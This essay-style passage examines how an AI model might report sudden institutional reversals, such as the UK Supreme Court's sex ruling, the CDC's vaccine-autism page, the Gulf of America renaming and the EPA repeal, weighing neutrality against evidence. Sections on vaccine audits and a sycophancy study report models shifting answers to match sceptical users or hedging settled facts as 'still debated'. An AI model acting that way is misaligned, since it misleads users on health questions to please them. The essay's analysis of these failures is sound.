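Journalists call this last problem false balance, which means presenting two views as equally supported when the evidence clearly favours one. *Balance as Bias* (Maxwell Boykoff and Jules Boykoff, 2004) examined how four leading American newspapers covered global warming between 1988 and 2002. Just over half of the articles sampled gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to it and the view that natural fluctuations could explain it, although climate scientists were nowhere near evenly split. Such coverage can mislead readers even when every sentence is accurate. In an experiment by Graham Dixon and Christopher Clarke (2013), people who read a "balanced" article about vaccines and autism were less certain that vaccines do not cause autism than people who read that the evidence showed no link.

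A defender of neutrality can reply that the developers' rules do not require balance of this kind. OpenAI tells its model to avoid "false neutrality" where there is no moral ambiguity or valid opposing view, and Anthropic requires factual accuracy on every topic. An assistant can stay neutral on whether a women's league should admit trans women while stating plainly what studies of athletic advantage have found and how uncertain those findings are.

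Defenders of neutrality can add that false balance is hard to establish on a purely moral question, because there is no evidence comparable to temperature records in the climate debate. A critic who accuses an assistant of false balance about fairness must first show that one side's arguments are clearly better, which is usually the point in dispute. This reply works for many disputes but not all, since OpenAI makes an exception for slavery and genocide, conceding that some moral questions have a clear answer.

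OpenAI's rule about proportionate attention should also prevent false balance, but it relies on both acceptance and evidence, and an abrupt reversal can change one without the other. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, Mowshowitz's 2024 review of the first edition, objected that the document favoured "bothsidesism" and let popular opinion decide what deserves attention and what is true. Official opinion can have the same effect. When the CDC changed its page on vaccines and autism in November 2025, the idea of a link gained official acceptance without gaining evidence. A model that classed the question as factual would have handled it correctly, because OpenAI tells it to emphasise the position with the strongest scientific support. A model that classed it as a controversy with several perspectives would have had to give acceptance some weight, without guidance on how much.

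### Whose agreement counts

Neither OpenAI's sentence about acceptance nor Anthropic's about consensus specifies whose agreement matters. This usually makes little difference, because institutions and the public tend to lean the same way or to be divided in similar ways. It could have made a large difference in the spring of 2025. In March, many British institutions had policies based on the view that organisations ought to treat a trans woman as a woman, and by the end of May some prominent ones had dropped them. In OpenAI's wording, acceptance could mean acceptance by institutions, in which case an assistant should have given the view less space within weeks. It could also mean acceptance by the public, in which case the assistant should have changed nothing until surveys showed that opinion had moved, or acceptance around the world, in which case one British judgment should hardly have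 mattered.

Anthropic's wording could produce an even sharper change, because its instruction to represent multiple perspectives depends on a condition, a lack of consensus, rather than a proportion. If consensus means agreement among institutions, a ruling and a month of announcements could create one, and an assistant that had been presenting both sides of a question would then present only one. A reversal can also reopen a question, as when a health agency abandons a position that nearly every other agency still holds. An assistant that relied on institutional statements would then start presenting that position as disputed, even though scientists had not begun to doubt it.

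Under the October 2026 Model Spec, the model should follow relevant social and professional norms, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). A model that infers those norms from announcements it finds online is likely to mistake a perceived norm for a real one.

Reversals also affect which words sound neutral. Some people regard "biological sex" as a plain description and "sex assigned at birth" as a political phrase, while others think the opposite. In April 2025 the UK's highest court used the first phrase in its ruling. If an assistant had then adopted it everywhere, many users would have thought it had taken a side, but it could not have explained the holding without using the phrase. An assistant can sensibly use the court's term when describing the decision and explain what the justices meant by it. It still has to choose its own words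 for the moral dispute.

OpenAI's exception for slavery avoids the problem because it does not depend on whether a view is accepted. In 1857 the Supreme Court protected slavery and millions of people supported it, so an assistant that divided its attention by acceptance would have given the case for slavery a great deal of room. But someone still has to decide what counts as a fundamental human rights violation, and both sides of the British dispute argue in terms of rights. OpenAI gives a similar instruction for questions with an obvious answer. Its example is whether tall people should be allowed to play sports, to which the model should reply that of course they should. Hardly anyone would call the answer obvious to everybody if the question were about trans women and women's sport. From the example, a model can tell the two questions apart only by noticing that people disagree about one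 of them, so it still has to decide whose disagreement counts.

### How teachers decide what is open

Teachers have argued for decades about how to decide which questions to present as open and which to teach as settled. The philosopher of education Michael Hand, building on work by Robert Dearden, defends a strict test in *What Should We Teach as Controversial?* (2008). A question is controversial only if people can reasonably hold opposing views on it, regardless of how many people disagree. Hand reasons that schools exist largely to teach children to think rationally, and that a teacher who presents a well-supported answer as one option among several misleads them about which answer the reasons support. Hand applied the test to homosexuality and concluded that the arguments for thinking it wrong all fail, so schools should teach that it is not wrong even though many people believed otherwise.

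Diana Hess, an American education researcher, pays more attention to politics. In *Controversy in the Classroom* (2009), she distinguishes open issues from settled ones and describes how an issue can "tip" from one state to the other. Women's suffrage, for example, was once an open issue in the United States and is now settled. In *The Political Classroom* (2015), Hess and Paula McAvoy suggest looking at whether an issue has traction in public life, for instance on ballots, in court cases or in party platforms.

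Affirmative action in university admissions shows how the two approaches apply to a reversal. The question was plainly open in 2022 by Hess's signs. California's voters had banned the policy at public universities in 1996 and refused to lift the ban in 2020, and the Harvard case was before the Supreme Court. The Court's ruling in June 2023 settled the main legal question. The moral question is harder to classify. Americans still argue about whether the policy was fair, but since universities may no longer adopt it, campaigners have less reason to put it on ballots and parties have less reason to mention it. After some years, a teacher who relied on Hess's signs might conclude that the moral question had been settled too, even though nobody had changed their mind about it.

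Hand's test would have a teacher divide the subject differently, into factual and moral questions. The evidence on the factual questions can be fairly clear. Zachary Bleemer (2022), for example, found that California's ban on affirmative action pushed Black and Hispanic applicants into less selective campuses. The moral question is how to weigh fairness to individual applicants against repairing the effects of past injustice, and reasonable people can disagree about it. A teacher should therefore report the evidence and stay neutral on the moral question. The Supreme Court's decision would not change this, because it was about the Constitution and a civil rights statute.

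Hand's approach is the better one for an assistant after an abrupt reversal. It makes nobody's agreement decisive, so a burst of announcements cannot open or close a question. The two approaches differ most over slavery in 1857, which was heavily disputed in courts, elections and party platforms. A teacher using Hess and McAvoy's signs would have presented it as an open question, while Hand's test should have ruled out the defence of slavery.

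Hand's test would have done so only if applied with good judgment, however. Chief Justice Taney presumably thought his own view reasonable, and anyone who applies the test must rely on their own sense of what is reasonable. A teacher who gets this wrong misleads one class, and parents or colleagues may notice, whereas a developer's mistake misleads everyone who asks its model. That wider reach is a reason to require strong grounds before a model treats a moral question as closed. The same caution would do harm on factual questions, where treating a settled matter as open can lead parents to refuse a vaccine.

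Neutrality is a reasonable default for the secretary's question about fairness. The assistant could explain that supporters of the outcome cite physical advantage, privacy and the purpose of a women's category, while opponents cite the harm of exclusion, the small number of players involved and the possibility of less sweeping rules. It could add the studies' findings and leave the verdict to the secretary, who would have a useful answer for a members' meeting. But an assistant could give this answer and follow every rule of neutrality without mentioning that the law had just been reinterpreted, that the regulator's guidance was provisional or that darts had not followed football. Similarly, neither of OpenAI's approved answers on affirmative action mentions the Supreme Court.

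## The case for reporting the change, its limits and the dispute

The best argument for reporting the change is that people on every side need the same facts. A neutral answer can leave the change out. In May 2025, a club secretary who welcomed *For Women Scotland* and one who hated it both needed to know that the regulator's advice on changing rooms was provisional. Reporting the change also explains to people who remember the old position why the assistant's answer has changed, and anyone who rereads an answer that gives its date a year later can see that it may be out of date.

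### The renaming of the Gulf of Mexico

On 20 January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered US federal agencies to call the Gulf of Mexico the Gulf of America. The order was narrower than most headlines suggested. It applied only to the waters over the US continental shelf, as far as the maritime boundary with Mexico and Cuba. It bound only the federal government, so companies, newspapers and other countries could keep using the old name.

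Google already had a rule for places whose official names differ between countries. Users in those countries see the name their own country uses, and everyone else sees both. After the federal names database changed in February, Google Maps showed "Gulf of America" to users in the United States, "Gulf of Mexico" to users in Mexico, and "Gulf of Mexico (Gulf of America)" to everyone else. Apple switched the label for American users a day after Google did. Bloomberg reported at the time that Apple planned to extend the new name to users worldwide, which would have differed from Google's policy.

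The Associated Press (AP), a news agency whose style guide many American newsrooms use, kept "Gulf of Mexico" while acknowledging Trump's new name for it, as Michigan Public's *Judge orders White House to allow AP access to news events* (2025) describes. In its style guidance of 23 January 2025, AP explained that a global agency needs place names that readers everywhere will recognise, and that the order had authority only within the United States. But AP adopted "Mount McKinley", the name that the same order restored to Denali in Alaska, because the mountain lies entirely inside the country. AP based the difference on how far the president's authority reached, which supporters and opponents of the new names could both check.

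A Google Maps user in Texas saw only the new name, with no indication that it was three weeks old or that Mexico rejected it. Mexico's president, Claudia Sheinbaum, argued that the United States could rename only its own part of the gulf, and said in May 2025 that Mexico had sued Google over the label. A user in London saw both names but no explanation. This is forgivable on a map, which has room for only a few words, but an assistant can add a sentence or two.

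### AP's exclusion from the White House

AP's compromise did not satisfy the White House. On 11 February 2025 officials told the agency that its reporters would lose access to the Oval Office, Air Force One and other restricted spaces unless it began using "Gulf of America", according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press's *The Associated Press v. Budowich* (2025). AP sued three officials ten days later. Judge Trevor McFadden refused an emergency order but said the ban "seems pretty clearly viewpoint discrimination". On 8 April he ordered that, while the case continued, the White House stop excluding AP because of its viewpoint.

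On 6 June, a panel of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit suspended the order AP had won, except for events in the East Room, pending further review (*Associated Press v. Budowich*, 2025). Judge Neomi Rao reasoned for the majority that restricted presidential spaces are not forums the government has opened for private speech. Judge Cornelia Pillard replied in dissent that membership of the press pool, the small group of journalists who follow the president, had never depended on an outlet's viewpoint until that year, The Hill reported. The full appeals court left the suspension in place in July. AP reporter Boone still described the case as ongoing in late September 2026, in *A White House press ban was lifted this week* (2026).

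This is easy to report badly. The statement "A judge has ordered the White House to readmit AP" was accurate on 9 April 2025 but badly misleading after 6 June. "The name of the gulf is before the courts" would be wrong at any date, because AP is suing over access and the judges don't need to decide what anyone should call the gulf.

In a newer dispute, Trump banned CNN, MS NOW and Politico from the White House grounds in September 2026 over their coverage, and Judge Timothy Kelly temporarily restored their passes. Boone explains that this first order relied mainly on the outlets' right to fair notice and a chance to respond. CBS News' *Judge blocks Trump's White House ban targeting CNN, MS NOW and Politico* (2026) reports that in October Kelly found the ban had probably violated their free-speech rights too. A user who asks whether a court has lifted "the White House press ban" could mean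 this dispute or the earlier one, and the answers differ.

AP's experience also suggests that reporting a change will not keep a developer out of political trouble. AP had acknowledged the new name, but the White House wanted AP to use it and punished AP for not doing so.

### What a full report contains

A full report has six parts: what changed, the date, the place, what the decision did not settle, who disputes it and what is still pending. Each one prevents a particular mistake. Without the place, a club in Belfast gets the answer meant for Liverpool. Without the unsettled points, a reader assumes that the Supreme Court ruled on football. On 16 May 2025, an assistant could have answered the secretary's two questions like this:

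> This is the position on 16 May 2025. On 16 April the UK Supreme Court decided that "woman" in the Equality Act 2010 means a biological woman, and that a gender recognition certificate does not change this. The equality regulator had previously advised the opposite. The ruling applies in England, Wales and Scotland. The regulator's interim advice is that trans women should not use the women's changing room in a service open to the public, but that trans people should not be left with nowhere to change. As you have one room for each sex, you may need to find a lockable single room. This advice is the regulator's reading of the ruling, and the permanent code that follows may differ. The court did not decide who can play in your league, and the regulator has postponed its guidance on sport. Football and cricket have restricted their women's categories, while darts has not, so it would be best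 to check with your governing body before you change who plays. Trans people are still protected against discrimination. Some campaigners say the regulator has gone further than the court did, while others say organisations should already be applying the ruling in full. The court's reading of the Act is binding on everyone unless Parliament amends the law or the court later departs from it. The justices said they were not deciding the wider public argument about sex and gender. I can set out the main arguments about fairness if your members would find that useful.

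Someone who only needs the rule could have had a much shorter answer:

> As of 16 May 2025, the regulator advises that trans women should not use the women's changing room, but that everyone should have somewhere to change. I'd leave the team's rules as they are until your governing body decides. The advice may change, so I'd check it again before next season.

The short version omits the court and the campaigners because neither affects what the secretary should do that week. It keeps the date, the source of the advice and the warning that the advice may change, because without them the secretary might pay for building work that the final code makes unnecessary.

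By December 2026, the assistant would have to replace the interim advice with the permanent code and add the three employees' pending application to the Court of Appeal, but the Supreme Court's holding would stay the same.

### Wikipedia's rules on attribution, weight and recent events

Wikipedia's volunteer editors describe disputed changes every day, with no one in charge to decide which side is right. Under their neutrality policy, they should state uncontested facts directly, attribute opinions to whoever holds them, and avoid presenting facts as opinions. An assistant that followed this policy would say that "sex" in the Equality Act means biological sex, because that is now the law, and not that the Supreme Court "claims" it does. It would attribute the advice on changing rooms to the regulator.

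The same policy requires editors to give each view space in proportion to its prominence in reliable published sources, and expressly rules out counting how many members of the public or how many editors agree. This standard is more precise than OpenAI's "level of acceptance". Its weakness after a ruling is that newspapers Wikipedia considers reliable can repeat the same error, such as the claim that the court had "defined a woman". An assistant should therefore take the holding from the judgment and use press coverage to find out who disputes what.

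Wikipedia's editors also try not to react too quickly to news. According to their guidance, early reports of an event often contain serious errors, and an essay on "recentism" recommends considering how an article will read in ten years. Under the policy on article titles, editors look at reliable sources written after a name change and adopt the new name if those sources routinely use it. In 2025 they kept "Gulf of Mexico". They also kept "Denali", based on what people were calling the mountain, although AP had switched because the president had authority over that name.

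Neither AP nor Wikipedia needed to decide whether the new name was a good one. AP's approach suits an assistant better when a user asks what the law or the official name is. Wikipedia's is better for choosing the assistant's own everyday words, because a single order can't immediately change usage.

### Overton pluralism

In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), Taylor Sorensen and colleagues proposed that an AI model could present the range of reasonable answers to a question instead of choosing one. They called this Overton pluralism, after the Overton window, the range of policies the public will tolerate at a given time. They count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it.

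Under this definition, institutional agreement matters only insofar as it affects public agreement. If the public's views on fairness in women's sport did not change in the spring of 2025, an Overton-pluralist answer should not have changed either, however many governing bodies changed their rules. The definition would also have admitted the defence of slavery in 1857, so it needs a further limit like the one in Michael Hand's test for teachers. The definition also fits legal questions poorly. The claim that a certificate changes a person's sex under the Equality Act is not a reasonable account of the current law, even if many people still believe it.

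Later work has tried to build and measure models of this kind. In *Modular Pluralism* (Shangbin Feng and colleagues, 2024), several small models, each trained on text from a different community, comment on a question before a larger model summarises their comments. For *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (2025), Elinor Poole-Dayan and colleagues asked about 1,200 Americans how well the answers of eight models represented their views on 60 questions. A score of 1 would mean that an answer represented every group of views the researchers had found. The models averaged between 0.35 and 0.41, so even answers that look balanced can leave out most viewpoints, though newer models may do better.

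A model with a perfect score could still give the secretary an inadequate answer because, like a neutral model, it could omit the ruling. Overton pluralism is useful for the fifth part of a full report, on who disputes the change, and for summarizing the moral arguments if the user wants that, but the other five parts need dates and documents.

### Doubt, length and selective use

A flag is a short notice that a position is new, limited or disputed. Lawyers may worry that adding one to a valid ruling makes it sound optional, and a vague flag can do that. If an assistant states the Supreme Court's holding and then adds "but this is controversial", a careless employer could conclude that the law is still up for debate. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) found that readers trusted a statistic only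 slightly less when it came with a numerical range, but a vague remark that the true figure could be higher or lower reduced their trust more. Court rulings are not statistics, but the finding suggests that an assistant should name the exact point in doubt. "The ruling is binding, and an appeal is pending on what it means for workplace toilets" leaves much less room for misunderstanding.

Flags also make answers longer. If every legal answer had six parts, people would stop reading them and miss the one warning that mattered. The assistant can include a part only when omitting it might change what the user does or believes, and give the rest on request. For example, someone who asks when Parliament passed the Equality Act needs none of these parts.

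Selective use is harder to fix. A developer whose staff disliked a ruling might, without quite meaning to, train its model to call that ruling contested and to state rulings they liked as fact. Users would have trouble noticing, since each answer could be accurate. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found that participants who saw warnings on some false headlines became more inclined to believe false headlines without warnings. Users might similarly assume that a ruling is settled if the model doesn't call it contested.

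A developer can test for this bias by writing a second version of a case with the same court, date, vote and stage of appeal but the opposite holding, then asking the assistant the same questions about both. In the reversed version of *For Women Scotland*, all five justices would accept the Scottish ministers' reading. The assistant should still say that the ruling applies only in Great Britain, that the court has not decided who can play in women's leagues, and that campaigners dispute the result. If it calls the real ruling "controversial" and the imaginary one "landmark", it is treating the two unequally. Setting both versions in an invented country would stop the assistant from recognising the real case.

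In 2015 the Obama administration changed the federal name of Alaska's Mount McKinley to Denali, and politicians in Ohio, President William McKinley's home state, objected. Ten years later Trump changed it back, and Alaska's legislature objected. An assistant that flags only one of these changes as disputed should be able to explain why. Its two reports need not be identical, but a fair report of either change would mention that Alaska preferred "Denali", which it had officially used since 1975 and had asked the federal government to adopt.

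The check can't show which differences are justified, so people still have to judge them. A model that flags everything would also pass, so testers should include rulings that hardly anyone disputes and count the needless flags.

### When to drop a flag

Legal databases have used flags for decades. On Westlaw, a research service for lawyers, a red flag marks a case that is no longer good law on at least one point. A yellow flag marks one that has been criticised or limited but not overruled, and a striped blue flag marks one under appeal. These flags depend on recorded events in later cases, so two editors with opposite politics should usually choose the same colour. An assistant's flags cover more than case law, so it is less obvious when to remove them.

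A fixed flagging period is unlikely to suit every abrupt reversal, because reversals vary widely in how long they last. If a developer flagged each one for a year, the flag on *For Women Scotland* would have expired in April 2026, almost four months before the permanent code took effect and six months before the Court of Appeal granted a hearing. A fixed period is still the simplest rule, and anyone could verify that a developer had followed it.

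Keeping the flag until appeals end would tie it to a legally significant event. This works well for AP's lawsuit, where a court could still reinstate the suspended order. It works less well for *For Women Scotland*, because the Supreme Court is the highest domestic court. A flag based only on appeals in that case would have disappeared on the day of the judgment, when people most needed it. The renaming of the gulf came from a presidential order, not a court, and a later president could reverse it at any time by signing another.

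The developer could instead measure how much dispute remains, for example by checking whether reliable sources still describe the question as open. This test is close to Wikipedia's rule on names, and the developer could apply it to orders and corporate decisions as well as rulings. But determined campaigners can keep a dispute visible for as long as they can pay for press releases and lawsuits. Moral disagreement about some rulings also never ends, and users learn little from a flag that stays up for fifty years.

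These rules work better together, because the parts of a report go out of date for different reasons. A notice that the position is new is for people who remember the old one, so it should run for a fixed period, though choosing one year or two is partly a guess. A warning about pending proceedings should last until those proceedings end, including any about what the ruling implies. A warning about provisional guidance should last until the regulator replaces that guidance. A note that people dispute what a decision requires should stay for as long as the dispute does. A legal answer does not need to flag moral disagreement, since the assistant can describe it whenever a user asks about fairness.

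If a secretary asks in December 2026 about changing rooms, the assistant should therefore state the Supreme Court's holding and its date, without adding a warning. It should present the code's rule on women's services as the regulator's position and mention the Leeds support service's case against that rule.

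## The case for keeping to evidence and argument

Even after reporting a reversal accurately, an assistant has to decide whether to change its own answer. The case for keeping to the evidence looks strongest on factual questions, because an agency can quickly rewrite a web page when no one has learned anything new.

### The CDC's page on vaccines and autism

Until 19 November 2025, the CDC, the US public health agency, stated on its website that researchers had found no links between vaccine ingredients and autism. That day it replaced the text. The new version, *Autism and Vaccines*, calls the statement that vaccines do not cause autism "not an evidence-based claim", on the ground that researchers have not ruled out a link with the vaccines given to infants. It also accuses health authorities of ignoring studies that support a link. The heading "Vaccines do not cause autism" now has an asterisk,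 and a footnote explains that the agency kept the heading because of an agreement with the chair of the Senate health committee. The chair, Bill Cassidy, is a physician who had backed Robert F. Kennedy Jr. for health secretary after Kennedy promised not to change such statements.

Several CDC officials said political appointees at the health department had devised the change without consulting the agency's specialists, who had always advised on such changes, according to CBS News' *CDC website is changed to include false claim about autism and vaccines*. Kennedy, a longtime critic of vaccines, later told The New York Times that he had ordered it himself.

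The CDC's updated page relied mostly on reviews from 1991 to 2021, which had found too little evidence to accept or reject a link between autism and the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. The Associated Press reported in *CDC website changed to contradict scientific conclusion that vaccines don’t cause autism* (2025) that the page "does not cite any new research", which is right with one exception. The page discussed a July 2025 study of 1.2 million Danish children, which found no association between autism and the aluminium in vaccines. But the agency picked out a supplementary result in which the risk of Asperger's syndrome rose with exposure to aluminium. FactCheck.org explains in *Revised CDC Website About Autism and Vaccines Is Not Evidence-Based* that the journal's editor had already answered this point. The secondary analyses made more than 540 comparisons,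 and at the usual 5% threshold about 27 would look significant by chance even if aluminium had no effect.

Medical bodies immediately rejected the CDC's new text. Susan Kressly, president of the American Academy of Pediatrics, said that more than 40 high-quality studies of over 5.6 million people had found no link between vaccines and autism. The wording was still in place on 23 July 2026, when the blogger Pezzulo (2026) quoted it in *Let's Talk About the CDC's Warning on Vaccine Safety*. The CDC had promised to update the page with results from a federal investigation into the causes of autism. Seitz and Armour (2026) reported in *Kennedy’s Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls as Trump Orders Baseless Changes* that the investigation had produced no evidence against vaccines by August.

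An assistant that deferred to the official source would have changed a factual answer that November without any new evidence, and parents might have acted on it. *Words matter*, from CIDRAP, an infectious disease research centre at the University of Minnesota, describes an experiment by Robert Böhm and colleagues with 2,989 American adults. Those who read the new CDC text judged vaccines riskier, and trusted the CDC less, than those who had not read it. The effect was similar whatever their politics. Many people have no firm view that would protect them from such a text. KFF's *A CDC Website Change May Contribute to the Public’s Uncertainty* (2025) reports that in April 2025 most adults thought it only "probably true" or "probably false" that the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine had been proven to cause autism, while fewer than 5% thought it "definitely true".

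Nobody appears to have published a test of whether chatbots changed their answers after the CDC did. The closest work is *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), which scored assistants on vaccine safety from 0 (anti-vaccine) to 10 (the scientific consensus). When users stated no views of their own, the GPT, DeepSeek, Mistral and Gemma models scored between 9.62 and 10, Claude scored 8.44 and Grok scored 6.98. The high scores are reassuring about most models' answers, but a model without access to the new CDC page could have scored as high.

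### Updating on the reasons

Under this position, an assistant looks at the institution's reasons, checks which are new, and changes its answer only as far as the new ones justify. The CDC's main reason was that studies had not ruled out a link between vaccines and autism. That was equally true in 2015, since no study can rule out every possible effect. David Mandell, a professor of psychiatry at the University of Pennsylvania, pointed out that nobody has proved that driving during pregnancy doesn't cause autism either. The agency was right on a narrower point, that researchers have not tested every infant vaccine individually for a link. An assistant can tell a parent this, as it could have before the CDC changed its page, and add that the evidence against a link is especially strong for MMR and that studies of the ingredients people worry about have found no link.

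An agency's announcement can still be evidence for a claim before anyone has read the reasons. Its strength depends on how much more likely the agency was to make it if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose an assistant puts the chance that some vaccine causes some illness at 1 in 1,000. If careful specialists would announce a link 90% of the time when one exists and 1% of the time when none does, their announcement should raise the chance to about 8%. If a minister who already believes in the link would announce it 90% of the time when it exists and 80% of the time when it doesn't, the announcement should barely change the estimate. These figures are invented, but they show why reports about who ordered the CDC change help in judging whether the claim is true.

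The rule can also make an assistant change its answer before the institutions do. In 2000 the American Academy of Pediatrics advised keeping peanuts away from high-risk children until age three. Gideon Du Toit and colleagues (2015) later reported a trial of 640 high-risk infants. By age five, about 17% of the children who avoided peanuts had a peanut allergy, compared with 3% of those who ate them regularly. US guidelines formally recommended early feeding in January 2017, almost two years after the trial. An assistant that kept to the evidence would have told parents about the result in 2015 and warned them to consult a doctor before feeding their child peanuts.

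### The repeal of the endangerment finding

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) found in 2009 that greenhouse gases from new vehicles contribute to pollution that endangers public health and welfare. This endangerment finding was the legal basis for federal limits on those emissions. The EPA repealed both the finding and the limits in February 2026. President Trump said at the announcement that the finding "had no basis in fact", so a user who saw only the news coverage could easily have thought the government had reversed its position on climate science.

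The agency's official reasons were mostly legal: it concluded that the Clean Air Act gives it no power to regulate vehicles to protect the global climate. It made no new finding about health and called it "unnecessary and inappropriate" to resolve the scientific questions, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Regulatory Reset* explains. In its August 2025 draft, the agency had also attacked the science, using a report by five contrarians whom the Department of Energy had picked. *EPA yanks attacks on climate science from endangerment repeal* (Chemnick, 2026) reports that the agency cut those passages from the final rule.

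An assistant therefore had good reason to change its answer about the law, but no reason to change its answer about whether greenhouse gases endanger health. It should have told a carmaker that the federal limits were gone and that 24 states had asked an appeals court to overturn the repeal, a challenge listed by the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program.

In *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026), EPA makes a claim that mixes law and science when it says its vehicle rules "have not and cannot have any material impact" on global climate change concerns. Kranz, Jenks and Dewey (2026) argue in *Eliminating the Foundation* that the repeal therefore still depends on a scientific conclusion. They have a point, though the conclusion also includes a judgement about what counts as material. In 2009 the agency put those vehicles' share of global greenhouse gas emissions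 at about 4%. An assistant can give that figure, explain that the rules would have removed only part of those emissions, and attribute the word "material" to the agency.

An assistant should also separate policy from evidence when it discusses vaccines. On 10 August 2026, Trump ordered the government to recommend fewer childhood vaccines. A parent needs to know what the government now recommends, but the order is not evidence about what the vaccines do.

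### Whether an assistant can judge the evidence

A critic can object that language models are not good enough at weighing evidence to be trusted with this rule, and the vaccine audit gives this objection some support. Grok's answers averaged 5.21 for users who described themselves as strongly sceptical of vaccine safety and 3.71 for moderately sceptical ones, although the evidence was the same for everyone. The CDC's page could also mislead a careless reader, because it has footnotes and quotes genuine reviews. To see what is wrong with it, a model has to know why one result among 540 means little.

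Models can also go wrong by hedging. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), a study of sycophancy (a model's tendency to put pleasing its user ahead of accuracy), gives the example of a user who asks how vaccines cause autism. A model that replies that the picture is "complex and still debated" fails because it presents a settled question as open. After November 2025, a model could have cited the CDC to defend that reply, but a dispute between a health secretary and nearly all the researchers in a field doesn't show that the researchers are divided.

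Deferring to officials would not remove the risk of error. If every assistant adopted whatever the CDC published, one secretary's mistake would reach all their users on the same day. A developer can reduce the risk by having its model rely on systematic reviews and on agreement between research groups in different countries, instead of judging individual papers itself. The model should also give its reasons, so that a doctor or a well-informed parent can catch an error.

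Official bodies often know more than their critics, and an assistant that keeps to the evidence should take that into account. For example, a drug regulator may see confidential trial data. If it suspends a medicine a month before publishing the data, the assistant should immediately treat the suspension as serious evidence and tell patients to speak to their doctor. The CDC had earned similar trust because specialists reviewed what it published, but they no longer reviewed what it published on this page.

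The extent of the damage to the agency's other pages is harder to judge. In The Transmitter's *Autism scientists push back on CDC’s inaccurate vaccine claims* (2025), the epidemiologist Maureen Durkin said most of the CDC's other information on autism was still accurate and helpful. The psychiatrist Eric Fombonne said he would not trust any CDC finding unless the agency released the full data and had specified the analysis in advance. Durkin's page-by-page approach suits an assistant better, since Fombonne's would reject a lot of sound advice. But the assistant must then compare important pages with other medical bodies' recommendations, because outsiders will not always learn who ordered a change.

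### What moral argument can offer

Nobody can run an experiment to find out whether a women's league should admit trans women. A critic can therefore say that "keeping to the evidence" means nothing on moral questions, or that it lets a developer present its own opinions as findings.

Moral argument can still show that a view is mistaken. The philosopher John Rawls described a method, reflective equilibrium, in which people test their principles against their judgements about particular cases and revise whichever they are less sure of. If a club member wants to exclude trans women because of their physical advantage, another member can ask whether the same rule should apply to darts. Someone who thinks inclusion always comes first should be able to explain what they would do about boxing, where a mismatch can cause injury. Such questions expose inconsistencies and false factual assumptions.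 Occasionally they leave a position with no good defence, as with slavery, which OpenAI already treats as a fixed exception to neutrality.

Evidence and argument often can't settle which of several positions is right. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls called some of the reasons for this the "burdens of judgment". The evidence is often complicated, moral concepts are vague at the edges, and people's different lives lead them to weigh the same considerations differently. Two people could accept every study, hold consistent views and still disagree about how much a fair contest matters compared with belonging to a team, without either having overlooked anything that a court could point out.

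An assistant should take seriously any argument in a judgment that bears on the moral question. In *For Women Scotland* the justices noted that service providers cannot ask who holds a gender recognition certificate. Anyone who thought that admitting only certificate holders was a fair compromise for a club should reconsider, because the club could not apply the rule. The argument would be just as good if someone other than a judge had made it. But most of the judgment was about how to read an Act of Parliament, so it gave people few new reasons to change their minds about fairness.

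This position doesn't require an assistant to have moral opinions. If the developer has trained it to stay neutral, a ruling gives it no reason to stop, and if it does express a view, the ruling alone gives it no reason to change that view.

### Principle and old training data

A model can also keep its answer because its training data predates the change. In late November 2025, a model with a June training cutoff would have told parents that vaccines do not cause autism. That answer would have been right, but the same model might have missed a real discovery in July. Asked about the Equality Act in May 2025, a model with a March cutoff would have given the old reading of "sex" just as confidently, and would have been wrong.

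A correct answer does not reveal which kind of model gave it. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026) points out that a model can comply with a medical guideline it has never seen, because older papers already gave the same advice. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) warns that models given updated guidance may stick to outdated training or defer too much to a flawed text. It proposes comparing successive and regional editions to test how models handle guidance that changes over time or differs between countries.

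Asking the model whether it knows about the change is a useful start, but a model can produce a principled-sounding explanation for almost any answer. Its behaviour across several kinds of reversal is more informative:

| What changed | Out-of-date model | Model that defers to officials | Model that keeps to the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agency reverses a factual claim without new research | Keeps the old answer | Adopts the new claim | Keeps the old answer and explains why |
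| An agency reverses its advice after a large trial | Keeps the old answer | Adopts the new advice | Adopts the new advice because of the trial |
| A top court reinterprets a statute | States the old law | States the new law and endorses it | States the new law and leaves its answer on fairness alone |

The second row is the best test of whether a stubborn model is principled, because an out-of-date model fails it. Testers would need closely matched cases. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026), for example, pairs an old and a new medical recommendation only if both explicitly concern the same disease, patients, stage of illness and decision. Without such matching, a model might give two different answers because the testers had asked two different questions.

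### The secretary's two questions

When the club secretary asks what the club must do, an assistant that keeps to the evidence gives the new legal answer, because a Supreme Court judgment is about the best possible evidence of what the law now requires. It presents the equality commission's interim guidance as weaker evidence.

An assistant that keeps to evidence and argument can answer "Was the court right?" more fully than one that follows institutions, because it can weigh the arguments about how to read the law. It might say that the justices' point about the pregnancy provisions is strong, and that the best opposing point is the phrase "for all purposes" in the 2004 Act.

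On fairness, the assistant would start with the research. Timothy Roberts and colleagues (2021) looked at fitness tests from the US Air Force, including those of 46 trans women. Before hormone treatment, the trans women did more push-ups and sit-ups than other women and ran faster. After two years of treatment, the differences in push-ups and sit-ups had disappeared, but the trans women still ran 12% faster. The study is small and its subjects were not competitive athletes, so it is weak evidence about elite sport. It may be more relevant to an amateur club, and it suggests that the answer depends partly on how much running the sport involves. The assistant would then explain that the members still have to weigh the importance of any remaining advantage in a local league against the harm of turning a player away.

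The assistant would have given the secretary the same answer about fairness on 15 April, the day before the judgment. If someone publishes a good study of amateur players next season, the assistant should revise its answer as soon as it finds the study, even if no governing body has changed its rules.

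## What institutional reversals show about public opinion and about the truth

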